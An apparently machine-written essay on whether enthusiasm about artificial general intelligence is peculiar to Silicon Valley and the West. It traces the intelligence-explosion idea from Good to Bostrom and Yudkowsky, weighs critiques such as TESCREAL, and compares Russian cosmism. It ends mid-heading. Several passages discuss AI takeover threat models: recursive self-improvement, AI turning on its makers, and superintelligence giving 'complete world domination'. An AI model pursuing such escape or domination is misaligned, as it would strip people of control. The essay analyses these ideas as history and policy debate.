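# Is enthusiasm about artificial general intelligence specific to Silicon Valley and the West?

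## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people can do. Many of the people best known for predicting it live in or near San Francisco, and they often add that something far more capable will follow and either save humanity or destroy it. Critics suspect that this outlook is specific to one Californian community rather than a general human response to the technology. Opinion polls complicate the picture. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* placed Americans near the pessimistic end of 32 countries, which is odd if enthusiasm about AI is peculiar to California. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reported warmer feelings about AI products in Asia and Latin America than in Europe or North America.

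The critics make three different claims, any one of which could be right while the others are wrong. The first is about where the belief grew up. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, wrote that the belief in imminent superintelligence "has long existed in corners of Silicon Valley" and had recently reached presidents and prime ministers. The second is about what went into the belief. O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* describes talk of superintelligence as "a cultural product" that Cold War strategists, internet philosophers and wealthy donors shaped in turn. The third is about who holds the belief now. A New York Times report of September 2026, which ran in Singapore's Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), described warnings of doom as "remote and distinctly Western" to many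 in China.

### The basic terms

Definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), by Fisher and Severini, two scholars of government at Georgetown University, defines it as AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks. Today's language models arguably meet the second definition already, but OpenAI's is much harder to meet. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) notes that some authors say language models already amount to AGI, and that others use the term interchangeably with "human-level AI", "strong AI" or superintelligence. Two people may therefore hold the same view of the technology even if one says AGI already exists and the other says it is decades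 away.

Superintelligence (ASI) means AI far more capable than people in almost every domain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book popularized the word, wrote of intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds" across many general domains (cited in AI Myths' *superintelligence is coming soon*). He wrote that such an intellect might do so by thinking faster, thinking better, or combining a large number of smaller intelligences.

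An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in capability once AI systems improve AI systems, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. In September 2026, a group of 22 researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, described such an explosion as years of progress squeezed into months, according to the Korean news report *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026).

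Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (余, 2026), a column for a Chinese financial site, repeats a definition from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that covers extinction and any permanent, severe damage to humanity's potential. That definition would include a world in which people survive under machines they can't overrule.

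### Three beliefs that people run together

"AI enthusiasm" can refer to any of these:

- AGI is possible and near. This is a forecast, and someone can hold it without much emotion.
- AGI, or the superintelligence that follows, will transform or end the human condition. The label for this conviction here is technophilosophical enthusiasm. It gives history a direction, and it includes fear of catastrophe as well as hope.
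- AI products are welcome. This is product optimism, a favourable feeling about AI tools and their effect on everyday life, which implies no belief about superintelligence.

Enthusiasm here includes dread because, as Fisher and Severini argue, the question of whether AGI will help or harm humanity arises only for people who already think it will transform society. Hinton, who signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the 2040s, disagree about whether to be afraid, but both expect enormous change. The critics find that shared expectation parochial.

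In practice, people can hold one of these beliefs without another. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", slang for convinced of AGI but not of superintelligence. This is one observer's reading of what companies say in public, so it is weak evidence by itself, but the combination is coherent. Someone could also be enthusiastic about AI without having any view on AGI, like a shopkeeper in Jakarta who loves a translation app but has never thought about AGI.

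*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries to a World Values Survey question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. It separates that judgement from using AI oneself and from being willing to hand decisions to it. The group of countries with the most favourable average was religious and traditional, and not especially optimistic about science, so the Californian story about AI is probably not what those respondents like about it.

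Separating these beliefs resolves much of the opening puzzle. The San Francisco prophets are famous for the forecast and for technophilosophical enthusiasm, whereas the polls mostly measure product optimism. High product optimism in Asia is therefore not evidence that Asians share the prophets' outlook, nor is American dislike of AI evidence that Americans reject it. American dislike might even be evidence that they share it. Ipsos attributes American gloom partly to a feeling that AI threatens "humanity as a whole", and a respondent who means that literally holds the fearful version of technophilosophical enthusiasm.

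Some survey questions do not distinguish between expecting artificial general intelligence and expecting more limited AI. More than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, according to *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index. A person could say yes to that whether they expect AI to end human labour or just to make their phone much better.

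### What "culturally specific" can mean

An outlook can be specific to a place because it originated there. In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the drive for AGI to an Anglo-American tradition. (DAIR is a research institute that Gebru founded, and TESCREAL is the pair's label for seven related ideologies.) The evidence for an origin claim is a record of who read whom and who funded what. Establishing where the outlook originated would not settle whether it is true. Germ theory, for example, came out of a few French and German laboratories and applies everywhere. Nor would it settle who holds the outlook today. 余's column takes its account of existential risk from Oxford and its forecast of AGI by 2030 from *Situational Awareness*, an American essay. This borrowing supports the origin claim, but it is also a small piece of evidence that the outlook has spread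 beyond where it began.

A prevalence claim is a claim that the outlook is more common in one place than in others. The phrase "Silicon Valley and the West" joins two groups that may have little in common on this question. If the belief were common in San Francisco but equally rare in Ohio, Munich and Chengdu, it would be characteristic of an industry rather than of the West. The comparison also has to be between groups that are otherwise similar. Comparing Californian engineers with the Indonesian public would confuse differences in nationality with differences in occupation.

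A content claim is that the outlook reflects the place that produced it. This could be true even if the whole world adopted the outlook. Individualism is one possible example. *Unsocial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper on the assumptions behind AGI, finds that accounts of AGI differ on whether intelligence is a property of individuals, such as an isolated human or a single system. O'Sullivan contrasts the superintelligence story with Indigenous data governance and worker-led data trusts, which O'Sullivan reads as treating intelligence as something that exists in relationships and particular contexts. But not every version of the idea is individualistic, since Bostrom's definition allows for a superintelligence made up of many lesser minds. A content claim is the hardest of the claims to test, because it depends on what another tradition would have made of the same machines. The best available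 tests are whether people elsewhere change the idea when they adopt it, and whether anyone developed a similar idea without contact with it.

The claims lead to different expectations for the groups one can observe:

| Claim | Researchers | Publics | Laboratory leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Believers abroad cite Californian and Oxford texts, or learned from people who do | The vocabulary arrives through translated books, films and news | Founders abroad name American laboratories as their model |
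| Prevalence | Outside the home region, researchers in the same field give AGI later dates and lower odds | Fewer people expect AI to transform or end human life | Leaders abroad talk about products and industry, seldom about a turning point in history |
| Content | Researchers abroad may agree on dates yet mean something else by intelligence or by risk | People picture different hopes and different disasters | Leaders adopt the word AGI and attach it to other ends |

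Laboratory leaders are the easiest of these people to quote but probably the least reliable, because their public statements may reflect their audience more than their beliefs. As O'Sullivan points out, a story about humanity's last invention helps to justify a very high valuation, and that incentive exists in any country with investors. A founder whose main audience is a government that wants factories to run better has a reason to leave that story out.

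### The rival explanation: belief follows capability

Perhaps geography has little to do with belief in AGI. On the evidence-driven hypothesis, people come to believe in AGI because they see machines do things they thought machines couldn't, and the belief appeared first around San Francisco because the strongest systems did. The 22 researchers offer evidence that might persuade someone. According to 정's account of their paper, AI's share of the code that developers approved at Anthropic rose from single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research tasks that AI completed with people only supervising rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

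If the hypothesis is right, national gaps should narrow as AI improves and good systems spread. Within each country, belief should be strongest among those who work with the best systems, so an engineer in Hangzhou should think more like an engineer in San Francisco than like the neighbours. Culture and capability could both matter. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts about computers with minds of their own, lists among the drivers of public belief both the abilities that AI systems display and a cultural difference between Western countries and places like China.

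"Gaps should narrow" needs some care, though. Bayes' rule, the standard arithmetic for revising a belief, is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the new evidence is if AGI is near than if it isn't. Suppose researchers in one country start at 30% and researchers in another at 1%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 takes them to about 81% and 9%, so the gap grows from 29 points to 72. Only when the accumulated ratio reaches something like 1,000 do they get to 99.8% and 91%. Better machines can thus push two countries apart for some time before bringing them together, and a gap that widened between two surveys would not refute the hypothesis. A gap that lasted for many years among people who use the same systems would count heavily against it.

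The sum also assumes that both groups agree on the likelihood ratio, which is doubtful. Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute over AGI turns on questions that technical knowledge doesn't settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether progress will follow its past trend. Someone who is sure that a mind needs a living body can watch a machine prove a theorem, put the likelihood ratio at about 1, and barely change their view. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reached a similar conclusion about the intelligence explosion in January 2026. It found that experts make different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data on its automation may not bring them to agree.

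This is a serious problem for the simple form of the evidence-driven hypothesis, but it does not show that the cultural explanation is right. The assumptions people keep despite the evidence need not differ by country, since even two researchers who share an office can disagree about whether minds need bodies.

Narrowing gaps in enthusiasm would also be ambiguous, because they could result from evidence or from borrowed ideas. A Chinese reader might become enthusiastic about AGI after using a strong model or after reading a summary of *Situational Awareness*. Timing and vocabulary can help distinguish the two. If evidence is the cause, enthusiasm should rise soon after a jump in capability, even among people who have never read the literature. People who borrow the belief tend to use the literature's terms as well.

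### When the same question is not the same question

Most of these tests compare survey answers across countries, and the comparison works only under measurement equivalence: the question must mean the same thing, and people must answer it in the same way, in each country. In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, wrote of 智能爆发. jacquesthibs renders this as "intelligence explosion" but reports that some Chinese readers take it as the looser "intelligence burst". Put the phrase in a questionnaire and an American who agrees that an explosion is likely has endorsed recursive self-improvement, while a Chinese respondent who agrees may only have said that AI is advancing fast. The Chinese figure could come out higher with no more belief behind it. (The usual Chinese term for AGI, which can also mean "general-purpose AI", raises the same difficulty.)

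Statisticians write an answer *x* as

*x* = *τ* + *λη* + *ε*

Here *η* is the strength of the underlying belief, *λ* is how closely the answer tracks it, *τ* is the answer a person gives when the belief is zero, and *ε* is noise. Comparing countries on how belief relates to age or education requires *λ* to be the same in each. Comparing national averages requires both *λ* and *τ* to be the same, a condition called scalar invariance. For example, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and Germany, using six questions about military uses of AI. Without scalar invariance, a gap between the Chinese and German averages on such questions might reflect only differences in how people in the two countries use the answer options.

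The way a survey is conducted can also create differences between countries. For a 25-country survey in 2025, Pew Research Center interviewed people by telephone in Canada, Japan, South Korea and most of the European countries, and face to face in India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and several others. If the interview method affects answers, it would create a difference largely between richer and poorer countries, which could be mistaken for a cultural one.

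Changes within one country are more reliable than rankings between countries, because subtracting one year's average from another's removes a constant *τ*. Stanford HAI reported that nervousness about AI rose more sharply in India between 2024 and 2025 than in any other country surveyed. If the pollsters kept the wording the same, that rise is easier to trust than India's rank, because any quirk in the Indian version of the question was present in both years.

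## How the Silicon Valley outlook on AI formed

The idea of an intelligence explosion reached California from Britain. The mathematician Irving John Good had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. He was at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory when the paper that made the idea famous came out (History of Information, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). In that paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, this machine could design a better one, which could design one better still, until people were far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control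 it.

Much of Good's paper is about brains, because he thought that building an ultra-intelligent machine would require a better understanding of how neurons represent meaning. He adapted a theory of the psychologist Donald Hebb for this purpose. Later readers remembered the idea of an intelligence explosion but mostly forgot the neuroscience. Good opened with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", so the hope, the urgency and the worry about control were all present by 1965. California played a small part in this. The paper grew out of talks at UCLA in October 1962 and at an engineers' meeting in January 1963, according to an acknowledgement reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

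The San Francisco Bay Area supplied an audience. The historian Fred Turner traces its history in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), largely through the career of Stewart Brand. From 1968, Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog* offered people living on communes tools and books, including works on cybernetics, a science of feedback and control with roots in military research. Members of Brand's circle later started the WELL, an early online community, and edited and wrote for *Wired* magazine. Independently of Good's argument, they passed on an expectation that computers would set people free and that a small group with the right tools could remake society.

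### From the singularity to the laboratories

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist in San Diego, gave Good's idea its popular name, the singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he quoted Good's passage and credited the mathematician John von Neumann with an earlier use of the word "singularity", but thought von Neumann had meant only ordinary progress. Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge wrote, there would merely be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He saw the arrival of such an intelligence as a point in history beyond which people could predict little. In a 2005 bestseller, Kurzweil added dates and a happier ending in which humans merge with machines.

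By then the idea had a community. In the late 1980s and early 1990s the philosopher Max More and others organised the Extropians, whose values included "perpetual progress" and "self-transformation". Torres, in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, calls them the first organised transhumanist movement. Three people from that circle matter for what followed. One was Nick Bostrom. Another was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher. The third was Ben Goertzel, whose 2007 book put the term "artificial general intelligence" into circulation. (Goertzel has credited the phrase to a former employee, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind.)

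Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast for the singularity and became frightened of it in the early 2000s. The Singularity Institute, which he helped found, began working to make a future superintelligence safe. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with Good's 1965 argument, cites Vinge and Kurzweil for the later term "singularity", and describes the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. In 2009 Yudkowsky also founded LessWrong, the website around which the rationalist community formed.

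Bostrom took the same concerns to Oxford. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the two groups' ideas mixed. One result was longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Its arithmetic can be startling. According to Torres, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Bostrom estimated that the future could hold at least 10⁵⁸ digital people. Cut the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ and the expected gain is

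10⁵⁸ × 10⁻⁴⁰ = 10¹⁸ lives

which is more than a hundred million times the number of people now alive. But it's doubtful that this sum moved many people. The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, points out that those who reorganise their lives around AI risk generally think dangerous AI is likely and coming soon. Someone who expects it within 30 years doesn't need 10⁵⁸ descendants to be alarmed.

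The idea of superintelligent machines spread quickly around the time Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. The reference list of *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) gives a rough chronology. Stephen Hawking and other scientists published a warning about such machines in April 2014. Elon Musk spoke of "summoning the demon" that October, and by January 2015 he had put up $10 million for research on keeping AI friendly. Timnit Gebru recalls that many people in the AI field laughed at such talk at the time.

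Some of the laboratories' money came from the same circle. Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Its early investors included Peter Thiel, who also backed Yudkowsky's institute, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who later co-founded two organisations devoted to existential risk. Musk, Sam Altman and others started OpenAI in 2015, and Thiel was among its backers. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and Gebru notes that it received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists.

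Investor lists show who paid, but they are weaker evidence of why the founders wanted to build AGI. Hassabis has called the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks, a Scottish socialist, the best picture of a world after AGI. Torres is also a critic of these movements and once belonged to them, but the Singularity Institute's own account of its intellectual origins gives the same main line of influence, from Good through Vinge to Yudkowsky. By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist was one of the 22 researchers warning of an intelligence explosion, much as Good had described it.

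"Anglo-American", the term DAIR uses, describes the origins of this outlook better than "Silicon Valley", which is too narrow. Good and More came from Britain, Bostrom is Swedish, and DeepMind developed in London. The readers, the engineers and much of the money came together in California.

### The Californian ideology

Critics have made three arguments that the content of the belief is local, as well as its origin. The oldest predates the AI laboratories. In *The Californian Ideology*, Barbrook and Cameron (1995), two academics in London, described a mixture of cybernetics, free-market economics and counterculture libertarianism that *Wired* was then spreading around the world. They complained that European artists and scholars were already copying the "post-human" philosophy of what they called the Extropian cult.

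Barbrook and Cameron wanted to explain how hippies and entrepreneurs could share a creed. In the longer version of their essay, they traced the answer to Marshall McLuhan, the media theorist whose work persuaded 1960s radicals that electronic media would dissolve big business and big government. Those who took up this idea on the left expected an electronic agora where everyone could speak freely, while those on the right expected an electronic marketplace where everyone could get rich. The two futures conflict, but people who think technology will deliver the good society by itself never have to choose between them. Barbrook and Cameron thought this mix of beliefs was held together by technological determinism, the belief that technology is the main driver of social change. They also thought determinism contradicted California's own history, since public money had paid for the state's irrigation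 and universities and for much of its computing.

Barbrook and Cameron discussed AI only briefly. They compared the search for it to the legend of the Golem, a servant made of clay, and argued that rich Californians wanted mechanical slaves because they could not rely on human ones. They gave little evidence for this insinuated motive. Their point about determinism has held up better. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, describes a doctrine that adds a value judgement to determinism, holding that technological change is progress and is better than any other way of solving problems.

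"The Californian Ideology" describes the hopeful, commercial side of Silicon Valley's present outlook on AI but misses the fearful side. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who calls AI development a moral obligation and thinks the probability of doom very low, fits the essay's description well. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wants governments to halt AI development by treaty and to enforce the halt by military strikes if necessary. That policy is far from the free-market libertarianism the essay describes. It isn't determinist either, since a treaty would be pointless if nothing could stop the technology. The essay's alternative has also fared badly. Barbrook and Cameron held up Minitel, France's state-sponsored computer network, as proof that the Californian model was "only one among many", but France switched it off in 2012.

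### The pattern of the apocalypse

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, looked for the source of this outlook in early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he compared that writing with popular science books on robotics and AI and found three elements in both.

The first parallel is alienation. Apocalyptic writers felt out of place in a corrupt world that they believed God would soon put right. In the AI books, the complaint is about the body, which tires, forgets and dies. This is the weakest parallel, because anyone who hopes for a cure for cancer is also frustrated with the limits of the body.

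The second is a heavenly new world. The faithful awaited the Kingdom of God. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, two of the best-known popularisers of such ideas, look forward to a virtual world where intelligent machines live alongside people who have left their bodies. In *The Coming Kingdom*, Bishop (2021) writes that both kingdoms are free of corruption, limitation, mortality and pain.

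The third is the transformation of the people who will live there. Early Christians expected purified bodies fit for heaven, and the AI writers closely resemble them in expecting people to copy their minds into machines. This would make people more intelligent, and also immortal, because the copies could be copied again. In a passage quoted by the theology and science centre CTNS, Kurzweil describes minds "freed from the enclosure of our skulls" and expanding their intelligence millions of times over.

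Torres extends the list by comparing AGI to God, an AI that turns on its makers to a demon, and freezing the dead for later revival to resurrection. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) applies Geraci's analysis to people who expect AI to end in disaster, which is a natural extension because apocalyptic stories have always included damnation as well as salvation.

Brennan answers the charge of "secular religion" by saying that atheists have looked for meaning and hope in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister in that. I think many historians would say a stronger objection is that the apocalyptic pattern is too easy to find. Marxists expected a corrupt order to collapse and a new one without suffering to follow. Climate scientists warn of catastrophe and urge people to change their ways. If both count as apocalyptic, the label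 doesn't separate fantasies from sound forecasts. The AI version also lacks the guarantee of God's victory that made the religious version consoling, and Yudkowsky thinks the most likely outcome is that everybody dies.

In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, Geraci traces technology's promise of salvation to Christian theology. If a Christian inheritance were necessary for such a vision, places without one should not have developed similar visions independently.

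### TESCREAL and eugenics

The most recent and most hostile of the three arguments comes from Gebru and Torres. They argue that companies are trying to build AGI because of seven overlapping movements, and that these movements descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children.

| Movement | Central idea | Associated people |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Use technology to overcome biological limits | Julian Huxley, later Bostrom |
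| Extropianism | Perpetual progress and self-transformation | More |
| Singularitarianism | Superhuman AI will transform everything | Kurzweil |
| Cosmism | Merge with machines and re-engineer the universe | Goertzel, after earlier Russian cosmists |
| Rationalism | Learn to reason better and reach true beliefs | Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | Use evidence to do as much good as possible | William MacAskill |
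| Longtermism | The far future matters enormously | Bostrom, MacAskill |

Gebru and Torres begin their history with the eugenicists of the early 20th century, who wanted to change the population over generations by encouraging some people to have children and discouraging others. From the 1970s, genetic engineering offered a way to change individuals directly, which Gebru and Torres call the second wave of eugenics. Transhumanists asked why anyone should stop at the best possible human when technology might produce something better. Huxley connects the two movements, since he was an early advocate of transhumanism, a word Globaia dates to 1957, and president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru had expected the connection to AGI to be subtle, and was surprised to find Goertzel's circle writing about "transhuman AGI" that would go beyond humanity.

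They also have evidence about attitudes. Bostrom sent a racist email to the Extropian mailing list and apologised for it after Torres found it, though Torres thinks the apology inadequate. In his academic work, Bostrom listed as an existential risk the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children than intelligent ones. This evidence is hard to dismiss as guilt by association, because a central figure wrote these things about the topic at issue.

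Gebru and Torres claim that Microsoft and Google's desire for profit is only part of the explanation. *Whose Safety?* (2026) goes further, arguing that fear of apocalypse drives believers to try to build AGI first, and that the "humanity" they hope to save excludes Black and marginalised people. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports a related charge from critics in AI ethics that elites worry about extinction because it is the only harm from AI that would also affect them.

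The usual objection to the TESCREAL label is that the seven groups are too diverse to share one. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Against TESCREALISM*, argues that anyone can discredit an idea by putting it in an arbitrary set with worse ones, but this set isn't arbitrary. Bostrom and Yudkowsky belong to most of the groups, and several of the movements grew out of one another. Brennan makes a better objection, while granting that Andreessen and Yudkowsky share premises that outsiders would find strange, such as that human minds aren't special and that the future will get very odd very soon. People can share premises in a debate without sharing a creed. Republicans and Democrats both assume that citizens should choose their leaders by voting, but that doesn't mean they want the same things. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and some spend their careers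 on malaria.

Torres's definition makes this worse by counting anyone linked to more than one of the movements as a "TESCREAList", which would include a LessWrong reader who donates to buy bed nets and has no opinion about AGI. Torres has elsewhere excluded effective altruists who care only about poverty or animals, which is sensible but concedes much of Brennan's point. Even the transhumanists disagree about what to become. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* contrasts Thiel, who would rather keep a body, with people who want to do away with biology. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, interviewed in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), object from the left that each of these philosophies has a progressive wing that the critics ignore.

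The claim that these movements drove the race is strong for the early years, when a company devoted to AGI had little to offer an ordinary investor and the first funding came from believers like Tallinn. It gets weaker as the sums grow, since a firm can spend billions on AI for commercial reasons without caring about posthumans. The claim of descent from eugenics is sound as a history of the word "transhumanism", but it has less bearing on the case for expecting superintelligence. Good's argument requires only that machines could learn to design machines, and no step of it depends on Huxley.

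### What an argument from origins can establish

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief because of where it came from. All three critiques encourage readers to commit it, although their authors also have other aims.

However, the origins of a belief do affect how much weight to give to the fact that other people hold it. Suppose that someone in the Bay Area's AI circles has a 60% chance of expecting superintelligence if it is near and a 50% chance if it isn't, because their friends and favourite books encourage the belief either way. Learning that this person expects it then multiplies the odds that it is near by only 60/50, or 1.2. A thousand more believers who read the same books add much less evidence than a thousand independent witnesses would. This is a reason to discount the consensus in those circles, but not Good's argument, which anyone can examine directly by asking, for example,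 whether each improvement in AI makes the next one easier or harder to find.

The history also helps to explain why people ask when AGI will come and who will control it. If they assume it is inevitable, they have no reason to ask whether to build it. Grba (2025), an artist and scholar in Belgrade, argues that speculation about AGI now influences computer science research, industry practice and political debate. Gebru objects that the people who think this way control so much of the funding that they get in the way of other work on AI.

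O'Shaughnessy gives examples of how this outlook affected policy in 2023. Britain built its AI summit around "safety", a word people often associate with superintelligence, rather than privacy, labour or democracy. The White House negotiated commitments that applied only to models more powerful than any then available. Altman, testifying to Congress, proposed licences for future systems and dismissed questions about privacy and copyright in existing ones. When officials treat AI as a national security issue, they also move the discussion to bodies such as the G7, where civil rights groups and poorer countries have little say.

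Whether that was a mistake depends on facts that the origin argument doesn't settle. O'Shaughnessy doubted in 2023 that the trend in capabilities would last, but so far it has. If superintelligence is a real prospect, officials were right to spend time on it early. Even then, people with a different history might have divided their attention differently, and the questions about privacy and copyright still needed answers.

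### Decisive strategic advantage

One idea from this literature that came to guide policy discussion is the decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* as a lead in technology great enough to allow "complete world domination". The writer Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, found Silicon Valley's views on AI easier to understand after learning the term. Wang writes that a superintelligence might provide such an advantage by crippling an opponent's military command through cyberattacks, or by improving itself so fast that the laboratory or state controlling it gains a scientific lead nobody can close.

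In the book the conclusion depends on timing. Let *L* be the leader's head start over the nearest rival, and *T* the time that an AI needs to get from the critical threshold to an unassailable position. Leaving aside theft and sabotage, the leader can count on winning outright only if

*T* < *L*

Bostrom treated the speed of an intelligence explosion as an open question, and thought a single project was less likely to become dominant if the explosion was slow. If it took weeks, a project with a six-month lead would finish before its rival began, and would dominate. If it took three years, the rival's own explosion would begin long before the leader's had finished.

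People retelling the argument can easily leave out this condition. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that superintelligence would give its owners a decisive military edge and urged the United States to build it before China did. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The commissioners may not have read Bostrom, but a crash programme to be first makes most sense if being first is decisive, which is the part of the argument that requires *T* to be small. O'Shaughnessy had warned a year earlier that belief in an imminent superintelligence could push Washington towards more extreme controls on selling chips to China.

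Wang, who expects a great deal from AI, disputes the other side of the inequality. Chinese laboratories trail American ones, but not by years, so *L* is small. Unless the advantage is decisive immediately, the United States could not keep a monopoly on superintelligence, just as it could not keep one on the atomic bomb. Wang prefers to talk about winning "the AI future", which would also require electricity, factories, and companies that know how to use the technology.

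Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the Lowy Institute article, adds that the atomic bomb is an ambiguous precedent. In the Second World War it mattered a great deal who got it first, since Germany or Japan could have used it to change the outcome. During the Cold War, being second or even fourth to get it made much less difference. On this view, the case for a race depends on how powerful AI becomes and also on whether America and China are already in a struggle for survival, which a theory of machine intelligence can't settle.

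## Visions of intelligent machines in Russia, India, China and Africa

About a century before Good's talk at UCLA, a Russian schoolteacher was developing a plan to abolish death, raise the dead and settle other worlds. If the outlook on AI described so far is specific to California, or even to the English-speaking world, nothing like it should have arisen independently elsewhere. It helps to compare the parts of this outlook separately, because a tradition can hope for immortality or a future in space without expecting machines to surpass people.

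### Russian cosmism

The schoolteacher was Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), who later became a librarian in Moscow. e-flux Journal (2018) sums up his "common task" as a project to achieve human immortality through technology. Fedorov, a devout Orthodox Christian, argued that each generation lives off what its parents built and then buries them. He thought it immoral to enjoy progress at the expense of the dead, so the living owed it to their ancestors to bring them back to life.

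Fedorov wanted nations to stop fighting and turn their armies and laboratories to controlling nature, starting with the weather. Scientists would then learn to prevent death, and after that to recover the scattered particles of dead bodies and reassemble them, until everyone who had ever lived was alive again. The Earth could not hold so many people, so they would have to settle other planets. Like Fedorov, longtermists think that people who aren't alive now have an enormous claim on those who are, but they mean future generations rather than the dead.

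Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a provincial schoolteacher, published the basic mathematics of reaching space by rocket in 1903. In 1926 he set out a sixteen-stage plan for leaving Earth, which went from rocket planes to greenhouses in orbit, then to settlements around the Sun, and finally to other stars once the Sun began to die. Siddiqi (2016), in *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism*, notes the "unsavory eugenicist worldview" that went with Russian dreams of mastering nature. The mixture of cosmic ambition and eugenics that Gebru and Torres trace through Anglo-American movements therefore appeared in Russia too.

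Writers disagree about how much influence cosmism had. e-flux Journal's *No Man's Space* says the young Tsiolkovsky spent "hours on end" in conversation with Fedorov, whereas Siddiqi, a historian of the Soviet space programme, says only that the two might have met. Siddiqi thinks popular accounts give cosmism far too much credit for Sputnik and Gagarin. Russians who dreamed of space in the 1920s had grown up on cheap science magazines and translations of Jules Verne and H. G. Wells, and the Bolsheviks had their own cult of technology. Fedorov's disciples printed fewer than 500 copies of the first volume of his writings and marked them "Not For Sale". The Soviet authorities sent one follower, Valerian Muravyov, to the camps in 1929 and shot another, the priest Pavel Florensky, in 1937.

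The evidence linking Fedorov's ideas to California is even weaker. Genovese, in *The Enchanted Biopolitics of Dark Cosmism*, finds Fedorov's themes throughout Silicon Valley, in Musk's plans for other planets and Thiel's interest in transfusions of young blood, but disclaims any direct connection. The Esalen Institute, a retreat on the Californian coast, hosted Soviet–American exchanges where visitors swapped ideas about cosmic immortality. Goertzel borrowed from cosmism most plainly, taking its name for *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010, when the Extropians had already been active for about twenty years.

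This weak record of influence makes cosmism better evidence against the origin claim. If Californians didn't get the hope of technological immortality from the Russian cosmists, people arrived at it independently at least twice. Cosmism is less useful for testing Geraci's view that such hopes descend from Christian theology, since Fedorov planned to achieve the Christian resurrection through technology.

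There is also no superintelligence in it. People do the work themselves, and e-flux describes human beings, as the cosmists saw them, as active participants in the world's creation. The philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev, who knew the cosmists' ideas well, did write about machines in a 1933 essay. According to *Reading Nikolai Berdyaev's 'Man and Machine'*, he wanted machines to help humanity reach goals beyond itself, and objected to people becoming mere agents in the progress of machines. His view conflicts with that of any transhumanist who would be content for AI to replace humanity.

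### China at the end of the Qing dynasty

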